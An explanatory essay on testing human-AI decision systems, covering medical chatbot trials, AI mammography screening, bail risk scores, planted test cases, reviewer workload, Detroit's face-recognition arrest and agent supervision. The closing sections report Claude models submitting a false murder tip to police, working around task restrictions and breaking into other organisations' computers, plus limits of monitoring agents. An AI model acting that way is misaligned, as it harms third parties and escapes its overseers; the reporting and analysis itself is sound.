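The trial took place between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. OpenAI told CNA that the models behind ChatGPT are now much better at answering health questions and that it has phased out the one in the study. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Google's Gemini now scores 97.4% on medical licensing questions. But the 2024 models already did well on the scenarios on their own. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether a better model with the same users would narrow or widen the gap between how the model does alone and how it does with users.

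Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, though the Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and over time, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026). Most of the newer research tests models without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used cases written by clinicians to test the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame the test, which forced the tool to choose from fixed options and kept it from asking questions. They compared how five models from early 2026 handled exam-style prompts and messages written as a patient might write them. This dispute is about what the models can do, so it can't settle whether patients would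 act on good advice.

Some developers are trying to collect the information that users leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) presents an assistant designed to ask people for missing context. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker, some of which prompted the model to ask follow-up questions, to test whether this would make the AI's list of possible diagnoses more accurate. Even if it does, people would still have to pick the right diagnosis from the list and decide what to do, and much of the information in the Oxford study was lost at that stage.

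### Should the model act alone?

If a model beats the pair, an office could remove the person. A good deal of evidence supports this view in decision tasks, where AI alone outperformed people by a wide margin in the 2026 meta-analysis. Doctors do not always add much to a model either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 did well by itself, but access to it did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a second trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better patient-care decisions than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not necessarily beat GPT-4 alone.

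When cases arrive complete, mistakes are easy to correct and the model is clearly better, the argument for letting it decide alone is strong. The benefits office already does this in part, because its caseworkers have little reason to read unflagged claims and the model in effect approves most of them alone. But a three-arm experiment usually leaves out several things.

Testing a model alone can leave out the work of preparing the case. In the Oxford trial, the models tested alone received a full description written by doctors, which no patient could have supplied. They also couldn't have acted alone in practice, because somebody has to notice the symptoms and go to the hospital. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing step the "preformulation gap". When models have to gather the facts themselves, their advantage can disappear. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026),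 models questioned a simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. GPT-4o diagnosed 17 correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, diagnosed 19, while trainee doctors averaged 29. Newer models may well do better, but before a benefits office credits a model with a correct decision, it should still ask who found out that the claimant's rent had changed.

Rare cases are also easy to miss. If a model makes a disastrous error on a type of claim that accounts for one claim in 1,000, a test on 600 randomly chosen claims has about a 55% chance of including none of that type. A model can also repeat the same error for everyone who uses it, and if it acts alone, there is no person who might answer differently. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot study, every team with a language model chose the wrong answer in 3 of the 18 emergency scenarios,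 while the answers of teams without one varied.

This is a reason to distrust a model's average score, but it does not prove that a human checker would help. A caseworker who has seen a thousand correct outputs is unlikely to catch the next wrong one. To find out, testers would have to plant cases the model gets wrong and see whether staff notice them.

The scores do not measure accountability. The office's duty to give claimants reasons is a good argument for keeping a person only if that person can understand the case and change the result. If a caseworker signs whatever the model flags, the office can name someone responsible, but the claimant does not benefit.

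Participants in the Oxford trial tackled at most two scenarios, so it did not measure the effects of regular use. People who use a tool every day may learn what to tell it and when to doubt it, but they may also lose the ability to work without it. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, the share of their unassisted procedures that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed, and that some other measures did not fall significantly. The evidence for lost skill is therefore weak so far, but the possibility matters to this decision because a person-alone score from before the AI was introduced may no longer describe the staff who would have to take over if it failed.

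Removing people could make the loss of skill worse, since nobody would get any practice. An office that wants to stay able to work without the model would have to test its staff unaided from time to time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that follow people through repeated use.

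## Testing the combined system in live service

Laboratory experiments can compare a person, a model and the two together on cases with known answers. A live service is harder to judge because cancers and frauds are rare, staff get used to the tool, and the right answer to many cases is never known. Breast screening shows how much the two settings can differ.

### Software that helped in experiments but not in clinics

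Older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the kind used in the British trial, looked useful in many controlled studies. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women with interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. With the software, the radiologists recalled 42.1% of the women with cancer, up from 32.2%, but also 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

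Clinics across the United States adopted computer-aided detection software in the 2000s. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that US radiologists read with the software and about 130,000 they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled) was almost identical. Clinics chose whether to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in so many mammograms.

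The different mix of cases may explain part of the gap between the experiment and the clinics. In the 2003 experiment, a quarter of the women had cancer, and the software led to about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If recall rates changed in the same way among 1,000 women of whom five had cancer, there would be about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. The software also marked something on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms. With cancer as rare as it is in ordinary screening, fewer than one in 160 marked mammograms would show a cancer, so radiologists could reasonably learn to dismiss the marks.

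### What the Swedish trial tested

The Swedish Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial avoided this problem by testing newer AI during ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

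The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Together with an earlier analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, they give this comparison:

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
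| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether the new workflow missed more cancers. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept the workflow if the data made it unlikely that its interval cancer rate was more than 1.2 times the control group's. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the workflow narrowly passed.

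That result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases" and gives counts of 82 and 93, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The evidence that radiologists found more cancers at screening is much stronger, since the confidence interval for the detection ratio ran from 1.09 to 1.51.

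The trial also does not show how much women benefit from having the extra cancers found. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate was only 0.21 per 1,000 lower, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding these is overdiagnosis. The sensitivity figure does not distinguish between the two, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

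MASAI tested a workflow that included the AI, the rule for choosing one reader or two, the marks on the images, and Swedish radiologists. It had no group in which one radiologist read most mammograms without AI, or in which two radiologists read every mammogram with it, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from directing a second reader to the riskiest images. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a different use of AI in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to a consensus meeting even if neither of them had picked it out.

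Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls the bar for adopting the method "rather low" because in principle a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing systems. That may be true in Sweden, but in the United States usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. There is then no second reading to eliminate, and a clinic that installed the software would be using it in a way the trial did not test.

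### When the right answer stays hidden

Screening programmes can count interval cancers because the cancers they miss usually become apparent later. With many public decisions, though, mistakes can stay hidden because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

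A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, dealt with this problem in a real court. After an arrest, a judge there chooses between a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) and cash bail (a deposit the person must pay before release). The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and about eight facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

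*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial randomised by case number. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the arrested person's job and family. The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the first year of the trial.

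The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the score and 948 with it. But the same number of bonds could still hide better choices about who received them. The counts for new crimes allow a closer look:

| Decision and what followed | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
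| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, count two kinds of mistake. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or demand cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The second kind is invisible, but randomisation makes it possible to compare how often it happens:

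1. Mistakes of the first kind fell by 1.1 percentage points when the judge had the score (22.4% to 21.3%).
2. Because the case number decided who got the score, the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups.
3. With the score, 0.7 points more of the group were such people with a signature bond. So 0.7 points fewer must have been such people with cash bail.
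4. The judge's overall error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower with the score.

This gives the difference between the two error rates, although neither rate is known. With these raw counts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the features of each case, used slightly updated data and found no significant improvement for any of the three risks. The trial is strong evidence against a large benefit, but a gain or loss of a few points remains possible.

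No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have done. Cases where the judge and the score agreed don't affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. When the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. The only cases without an answer are those where the judge demanded cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond, which made up 9.4% of cases when the judge did not see the score and 7.4% when the judge did. The two ends of the range come from assuming that all of these people would have committed a crime if given a signature bond, and then that none would.

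Even with this uncertainty, the score did worse than the judge in some respects. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%, and it would have imposed significantly more needless bail without clearly preventing more crime. Whether the judge is preferable depends on how much each mistake matters. The data favour the judge if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. In the comparison with new violent crime, they favour the judge even if needless bail is only 0.35 times as bad.

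Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the facts used to calculate the score. Newer models might do better, and researchers could test them on the same cases without another trial, because the method needs only the models' recommendations. But a model that sees only a criminal record would still lack the police account that the judge read.

The trial has other limits. The same judge handled cases with and without the score, and may have learned from the score how to assess the other cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen, and used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible. Their definition of a mistake also ignores whether cash bail would have prevented a crime, so cash bail counts as correct even for someone who would commit a crime whatever the judge did. These are interim results, and the journal version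 by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) presents them as an illustration of the method.

A benefits office could copy the design by hiding the model's flag on half of its claims. But while a released person's new arrest is recorded, a fraudulent claim that the office pays may never be discovered. The office would therefore also need to investigate a random sample of the claims it pays, including ones the model did not flag.

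### Monitoring after launch

A trial tests a service over a fixed period. Monitoring, which EU law requires for some AI systems, is meant to reveal what changes afterwards. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026) argues that UK government checks are concentrated before launch, and proposes a separate stage when a service goes live. In its example, a department uses AI to route letters to teams. During the first weeks, staff record the mix of letters, the share that reach the right team, how long this takes and whether it differs between demographic groups. They then set a limit for each measure and decide who must act when it is crossed.

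Without such a baseline, a manager cannot tell whether this month's figures are unusual. The proposal drew on about six discussions with officials, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves a service. The first weeks may also be a poor baseline for how staff behave, because they may check a new tool more carefully than one they have used for a year.

Override rates may reveal little about whether a system improves decisions, although they are an obvious thing to monitor because the software can record them automatically. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 24% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, but an official monitoring only override rates would not have known that.

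Changes in the override rate are just as hard to read. Suppose that it falls from 65% to 56% in the careful benefits office. Two invented explanations fit equally well:

| | Better model, same staff | Same model, less careful staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags each month | 245 | 490 |
| Correct flags each month | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong flags that staff override | 80% | 68% |
| Correct flags that staff override | 20% | 20% |
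| Overall override rate | 56% | 56% |
| Honest claims stopped each month | 49 | 156 |

The office used to stop 98 honest claims a month, so the same fall in overrides could mean that mistakes had halved or that they had risen by more than half. The total number of flags would help a manager tell these cases apart, but the manager would have to check the decisions to find out how many mistakes the staff were making.

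### Planted test cases

Airports can test security screeners during normal work using cases with known answers. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item. The system then shows them whether the item was planted and records whether they caught it. Planted items also keep screeners alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

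Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. To answer this, they measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck, such as being shown more difficult images.

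A longer test is more reliable. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a predicted reliability of:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The airport's data fitted this formula well. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Reaching 0.9 would take about 390 images, according to the formula. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

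They then checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better on covert tests, and their odds of passing were nearly 50% higher for a one standard deviation increase in score. However, screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, and screeners in earlier research judged about a third of planted images unrealistic. The scores are therefore better for comparing staff or following a trend than for estimating how many real threats get through.

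Planted images also become less useful if they are too easy. The airport's average score rose to more than 90% over the four years, and the differences between screeners shrank. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images, compared with 93 at the start. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

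A benefits office could plant fictitious claims with wrong flags and see how many its caseworkers override. It would also need to include some claims with correct flags, or a caseworker who overrode everything would get a perfect score. The airport system has a similar weakness, since its records could not be used to measure how often screeners raised false alarms. The office would also have to tell staff that it runs such tests and make sure that no fictitious claim led to a real payment or letter.

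Small offices could not use this method to judge individual caseworkers. If ten caseworkers share 650 flags a month and 3% more are planted, each sees about two planted claims a month and would need over four years to see 100. But the whole office would see about 120 in six months. If two-thirds of those were wrongly flagged, the office could estimate the share of wrong flags its staff catch to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to easily distinguish the careful office from the hurried one.

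Buser and colleagues warn against dropping covert tests. Screeners who encounter threats only as planted images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that nothing was planted in it. Planted images also do not test hand searches. In a benefits office, planted claims would test how caseworkers judge a file but not whether a claimant can get through by phone to correct it.

### Do staff keep their skills?

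Tests of staff working with the model do not show how well they would cope without it. A Polish colonoscopy study published in 2025 suggested that doctors lose skill once AI becomes routine, but its design was weak, and a more recent trial did not find the same effect.

For Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

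| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Their rate looked higher afterwards than before, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for patient differences and other factors. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase. The trial did not find that doctors lost skill or learned anything lasting from using the AI.

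This evidence is somewhat reassuring but inconclusive. Doctors aimed to do only about 100 procedures with AI, but skills may fade over years of use. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures afterwards. In addition, the Polish study measured precancerous growths, while the Norwegian one measured larger polyps of any kind.

When an office tests its staff without the model, it should preferably use cases whose answers it knows. The Norwegian results suggest that it should pay particular attention to new staff. Someone who has always worked with the model may seem competent because of its help, and without such a test a manager would not discover this until the model failed.

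### When to test again

A new version of the model can change a workflow even if the staff and the rules stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software that MASAI used. Version 1.7 gave its highest score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with that score hardly changed (45.0% and 44.5%).

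This looks like an improvement because, under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would read more of the mammograms that show cancer. But a radiologist who reads the remaining mammograms alone would see even fewer cancers and might become less alert. The comparison used past mammograms, so it could not measure this effect on alertness. A clinic that installs the new version should therefore check interval cancers and recalls among women whose mammograms only one radiologist reads.

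A different setting can also make an old threshold unsuitable. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, and the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to adjust the AI's threshold for recommending a recall.

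Running a model silently like this takes little effort and can find such problems before they harm anybody. But it tests only the model, because staff cannot react to advice they do not see. The benefits office could run an updated model silently for a month to check its flags, then plant test claims once caseworkers are using it. It would need to plant test claims again after a large change in staff or workload, even if the supplier had not changed the model.

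## Workload, authority and the right to appeal

Planted claims can show whether caseworkers notice a wrong flag. Their employer largely determines whether they have time to notice it and whether noticing helps the claimant, because it decides how many files they get, how managers treat staff who disagree with the computer, and who listens to the claimant afterwards.

### How long a check can take

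Suppose an agency asks one reviewer to approve or reject 600 machine recommendations in a seven-hour day. That leaves 42 seconds for each case if the reviewer never takes a break. If reading a file properly takes six minutes, the reviewer can read 70 files a day, and the agency would need nine reviewers to cover all 600.

Rejecting recommendations leaves less time for other cases. Approving one may take a single click, while rejecting it usually means writing down a reason. If each rejection takes five minutes and the reviewer rejects 30 cases, the rejections take two and a half hours, which leaves about 28 seconds for each of the other 570 cases. Reviewers who are behind schedule therefore have a reason to approve, even if no manager has asked them to.

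A sensible reviewer with 600 cases in a day might spend ten seconds on each of 560, leaving about eight minutes for each of the other 40. Most participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI grading would probably have chosen something like this. It works only if ten seconds is enough to tell which 40 cases need more time. Irregular earnings might show on the first screen of a benefits claim, but a missing letter from an employer would not.

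An auditor can do these calculations from a staffing plan before the agency buys anything. The results can show that a check is impossible, but they cannot prove that a check works, since staff with plenty of time may still defer to the model.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, links the scheme to the job centres' search for efficiency after the 2007 financial crisis. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of unemployed people were given the profile for those lacking "employment potential", which shut them out of most programmes for getting people into work.

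The software scored 24 pieces of information about each person. Some, such as age and education, came from the person's registration, and the rest came from an interview in which a clerk asked set questions and typed in the answers. The software added up the points and proposed a profile, which the clerk could change. Clerks did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the official figure given in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

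Like any override rate, the figure means little without knowing how often the software was right, and "right" is hard to define here. The profile was a judgement about who should get help, and someone refused a training course never finds out whether it would have led to a job. Clerks also typed in the answers, so some may have steered the result before the software calculated it, and this would not appear in the statistics as an override.

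Researchers attributed the clerks' reluctance to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last is automation bias. Training on the software's weaknesses might have changed that belief, but the clerks' workload and supervisors would have stayed the same.

The people being profiled could not make up for the missing check. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they had no right to know what data the system used or how it affected the result, and could not challenge the result or demand that a person intervene. If a clerk entered a wrong answer, the person concerned had no way to find the mistake.

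In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government had set the rules on collecting this data in the wrong kind of legal instrument, and the government dropped the system the following year. The ruling was about procedure, so nobody had to establish how many people the software had misclassified. Dropping the software did not give clerks more time. The OECD finds that Polish local administrations, especially in poorer regions, still rarely set aside money for job centre staff, and a 2025 reform widened the range of people the centres serve.

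### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

The clerks in Poland rarely used the check they had. The Detroit police made several checks before arresting Robert Williams, and all of them failed.

Kashmir Hill reported on the case in The New York Times in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). In October 2018, someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The shop's security video showed a man in a cap who never looked at the camera. An examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video through face recognition software, which compared it with the state's collection of 49 million photographs.

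Such software returns the most similar faces it can find, whether or not the culprit is in the collection. If only one photograph in 100,000 resembled the thief closely enough to mislead the software, the collection would contain 490 of them. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, his expired driving licence came ninth on the list. The examiner sent his name to the Detroit police in a report with a warning, in capital letters, that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest.

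The next step should have been to look for other evidence, such as where Williams had been that day. Instead, a detective put his photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had not witnessed the theft but had watched the same video. She picked Williams.

This check mostly repeated the first one, although it looked independent. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone comparing faces with that video was likely to pick him too. A magistrate then approved a warrant. Everyone involved seems to have had some reason to think someone else had done the real checking, since the examiner expected an investigation and the magistrate could assume one had taken place.

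Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When he put the picture of the thief next to his own face, the detectives could see that it was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the case. Williams was best placed to correct the mistake, but he couldn't do so until he was in custody because nobody had told him about the match.

The settlement of his lawsuit in June 2024 gave him $300,000 and changed how the police work:

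- Officers may not arrest someone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence first.
- The department must train officers in the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rate for people of colour.
- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

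None of these terms changes the algorithm itself, and that seems right. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of the arrest, said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. A lead that is usually wrong can still help an investigator who treats it as a lead, and a somewhat better algorithm would not have protected Williams from a line-up that could only confirm the algorithm's mistake.

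The settlement's weakness is that it depends on officers following rules, and they had already gone against the warning on the examiner's report. It adds a court that can act if officers ignore the rules and a review that can show whether they have. Its drawback is that the police will sometimes have the right suspect but not enough other evidence to hold a line-up.

### The moral crumple zone

Craig blamed the Williams arrest on sloppy detective work. He had a point, but the explanation also suited the department, which had bought the software and allowed line-ups of this kind.

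Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The operator is the person nearest to the accident but may have had little control over it. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Many accounts blamed the operators for leaving a valve open. But the valve had stuck, and a light in the control room showed only that it had received the command to close.

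A 2018 death in Arizona shows why workload matters. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road, while the operator monitoring the car was looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and not guarding against complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

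Sometimes the nearest person is at fault, and an employee who ignores a plain warning should not escape blame because the employer also made mistakes. It helps to ask what another competent person would have done in the same job. In the benefits office, almost any caseworker with a few minutes per file would wrongly stop many payments, so replacing the staff would achieve little. In Detroit, another detective could have asked Williams where he was on the day of the theft, so the detective on the case bears some of the blame. But Detroit police also arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after false face recognition matches, and one detective's carelessness is unlikely to account for all three arrests.

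Blaming one employee also gives an organisation less reason to examine the procedure, so the next person in the job has to work with the same one.

### Supervising agents

The reviewers discussed so far judged one recommendation at a time. An AI agent uses a model to carry out a series of actions, such as searching records, filling in forms and sending messages, without a person directing each step, so its supervisor has to judge actions that may already have taken effect.

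Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The record of what an agent did is long and hard to follow, so users take shortcuts. For example, experienced software developers have relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it will do, and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile, users get less practice at the task itself. Companies may then count hasty approvals as successes when they retrain the agent, which would reward it for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim.

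Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The paper reviews other people's research and offers the retraining loop as a possibility. Evidence that people lose skills is mixed, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed. Approval fatigue needs less proof, because an agent that asks for permission 600 times a day puts its user in the same position as the reviewer with 42 seconds per case. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people can evaluate search results at their own pace, while an agent's user has to follow a plan that is already running.

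An office could give up on approving every action and check a random sample afterwards. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer reads 2% of them. Each time a fault occurs, it has a 98% chance of falling outside the sample. If it occurs ten times, the chance that the reviewer sees none of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82%. Reading more actions reduces that chance, but one reviewer then has less time for each:

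| Share of actions in the sample | Actions to read each day | Time for each | Chance that a fault occurring ten times stays out of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 126 seconds | 82% |
| 5% | 500 | 50 seconds | 60% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 25 seconds | 35% |
| 26% | 2,600 | 10 seconds | 5% |

The table overstates the advantage of the last row because it assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. Suppose the reviewer recognises 80% of faults with two minutes to read each action and 10% with ten seconds. The fault then has an 85% chance of going unnoticed with the small sample and 77% with the large one, so reading 13 times as many actions hardly helps. To read 26% of the actions at two minutes each, the office would need 13 reviewers.

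Sampling works better for faults that persist. If a fault occurs ten times a day, a 2% sample has a 95% chance of including at least one instance after about 15 days. That may be soon enough for a misspelt letter, but not for a wrongly stopped payment. A fault that occurs only once has a 98% chance of not being sampled.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages belonged to a police site that asks the public for information about murders, and the model filled in the form and submitted it.

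*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (The Pulse of NH) reproduces the tip, which mentioned "someone matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) points out that the page had not described a suspect and that the model left the contact fields blank.

The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that these "did not rule out form submissions". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the company disclosed that day involved Claude working around a restriction when it could not complete a task. By Anthropic's account of the instructions, the false tip was different, because the people who wrote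 them had not prohibited submitting forms.

No supervisor noticed the model's false tip for 72 days. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Officials did not explain why. *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports the police's statement that tips need human review and vetting before any follow-up. Detectives would therefore probably not have acted on this one immediately, even without the spam filter. Both safeguards belonged to the police, who had not agreed to take part in the test.

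Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of all these incidents as minimal. That is a fair description of what happened but weaker evidence about supervision, because the supervisors had nothing to do with the good outcome.

Nobody noticed sooner, perhaps because Anthropic had so many records to check. Earlier in the summer, it had searched for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) missed one incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent 42 seconds on each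 would need about 15,300 working days, or roughly 70 years.

At this scale, a company has little choice but to use AI to check AI. But AI reviewers built on similar models may overlook the same things, and a search finds only what its designers thought to look for. The wider search found no other incident as severe as the break-ins. Anthropic considers the false tip much less severe, so that result could be accurate without helping the Philadelphia police.

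### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give each reviewer fewer decisions. Spending six minutes on each of 600 cases would mean paying nine reviewers instead of one. An agency that cannot afford this could ask its one reviewer to check 70 randomly chosen cases properly and accept the machine's decisions on the other 530 without review. The agency would learn more about how often the machine is wrong than from 600 hurried approvals, and it could honestly tell the public that a person had not checked most decisions. The people in the other 530 cases would lose a check that was doing little for them. In some services, the law would not allow cases to go unreviewed.

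Mitchell and colleagues also suggest compulsory breaks, shifts, and rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work, all of which take staff time. They propose using planted errors to decide when a supervisor needs a rest, and tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before. As they acknowledge, this is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge performance. Review times may also stop being informative once staff know they are tracked, because anyone can leave a file open without reading it.

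Limiting what agents may do can be more effective than watching them more closely. Suppose that only 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions affect anybody outside the office, such as sending a letter or changing a payment. One reviewer could read all 100 before they took effect, with about four minutes for each. The reviewer would therefore read any false letter, whereas a sample would have a 98% chance of missing it.

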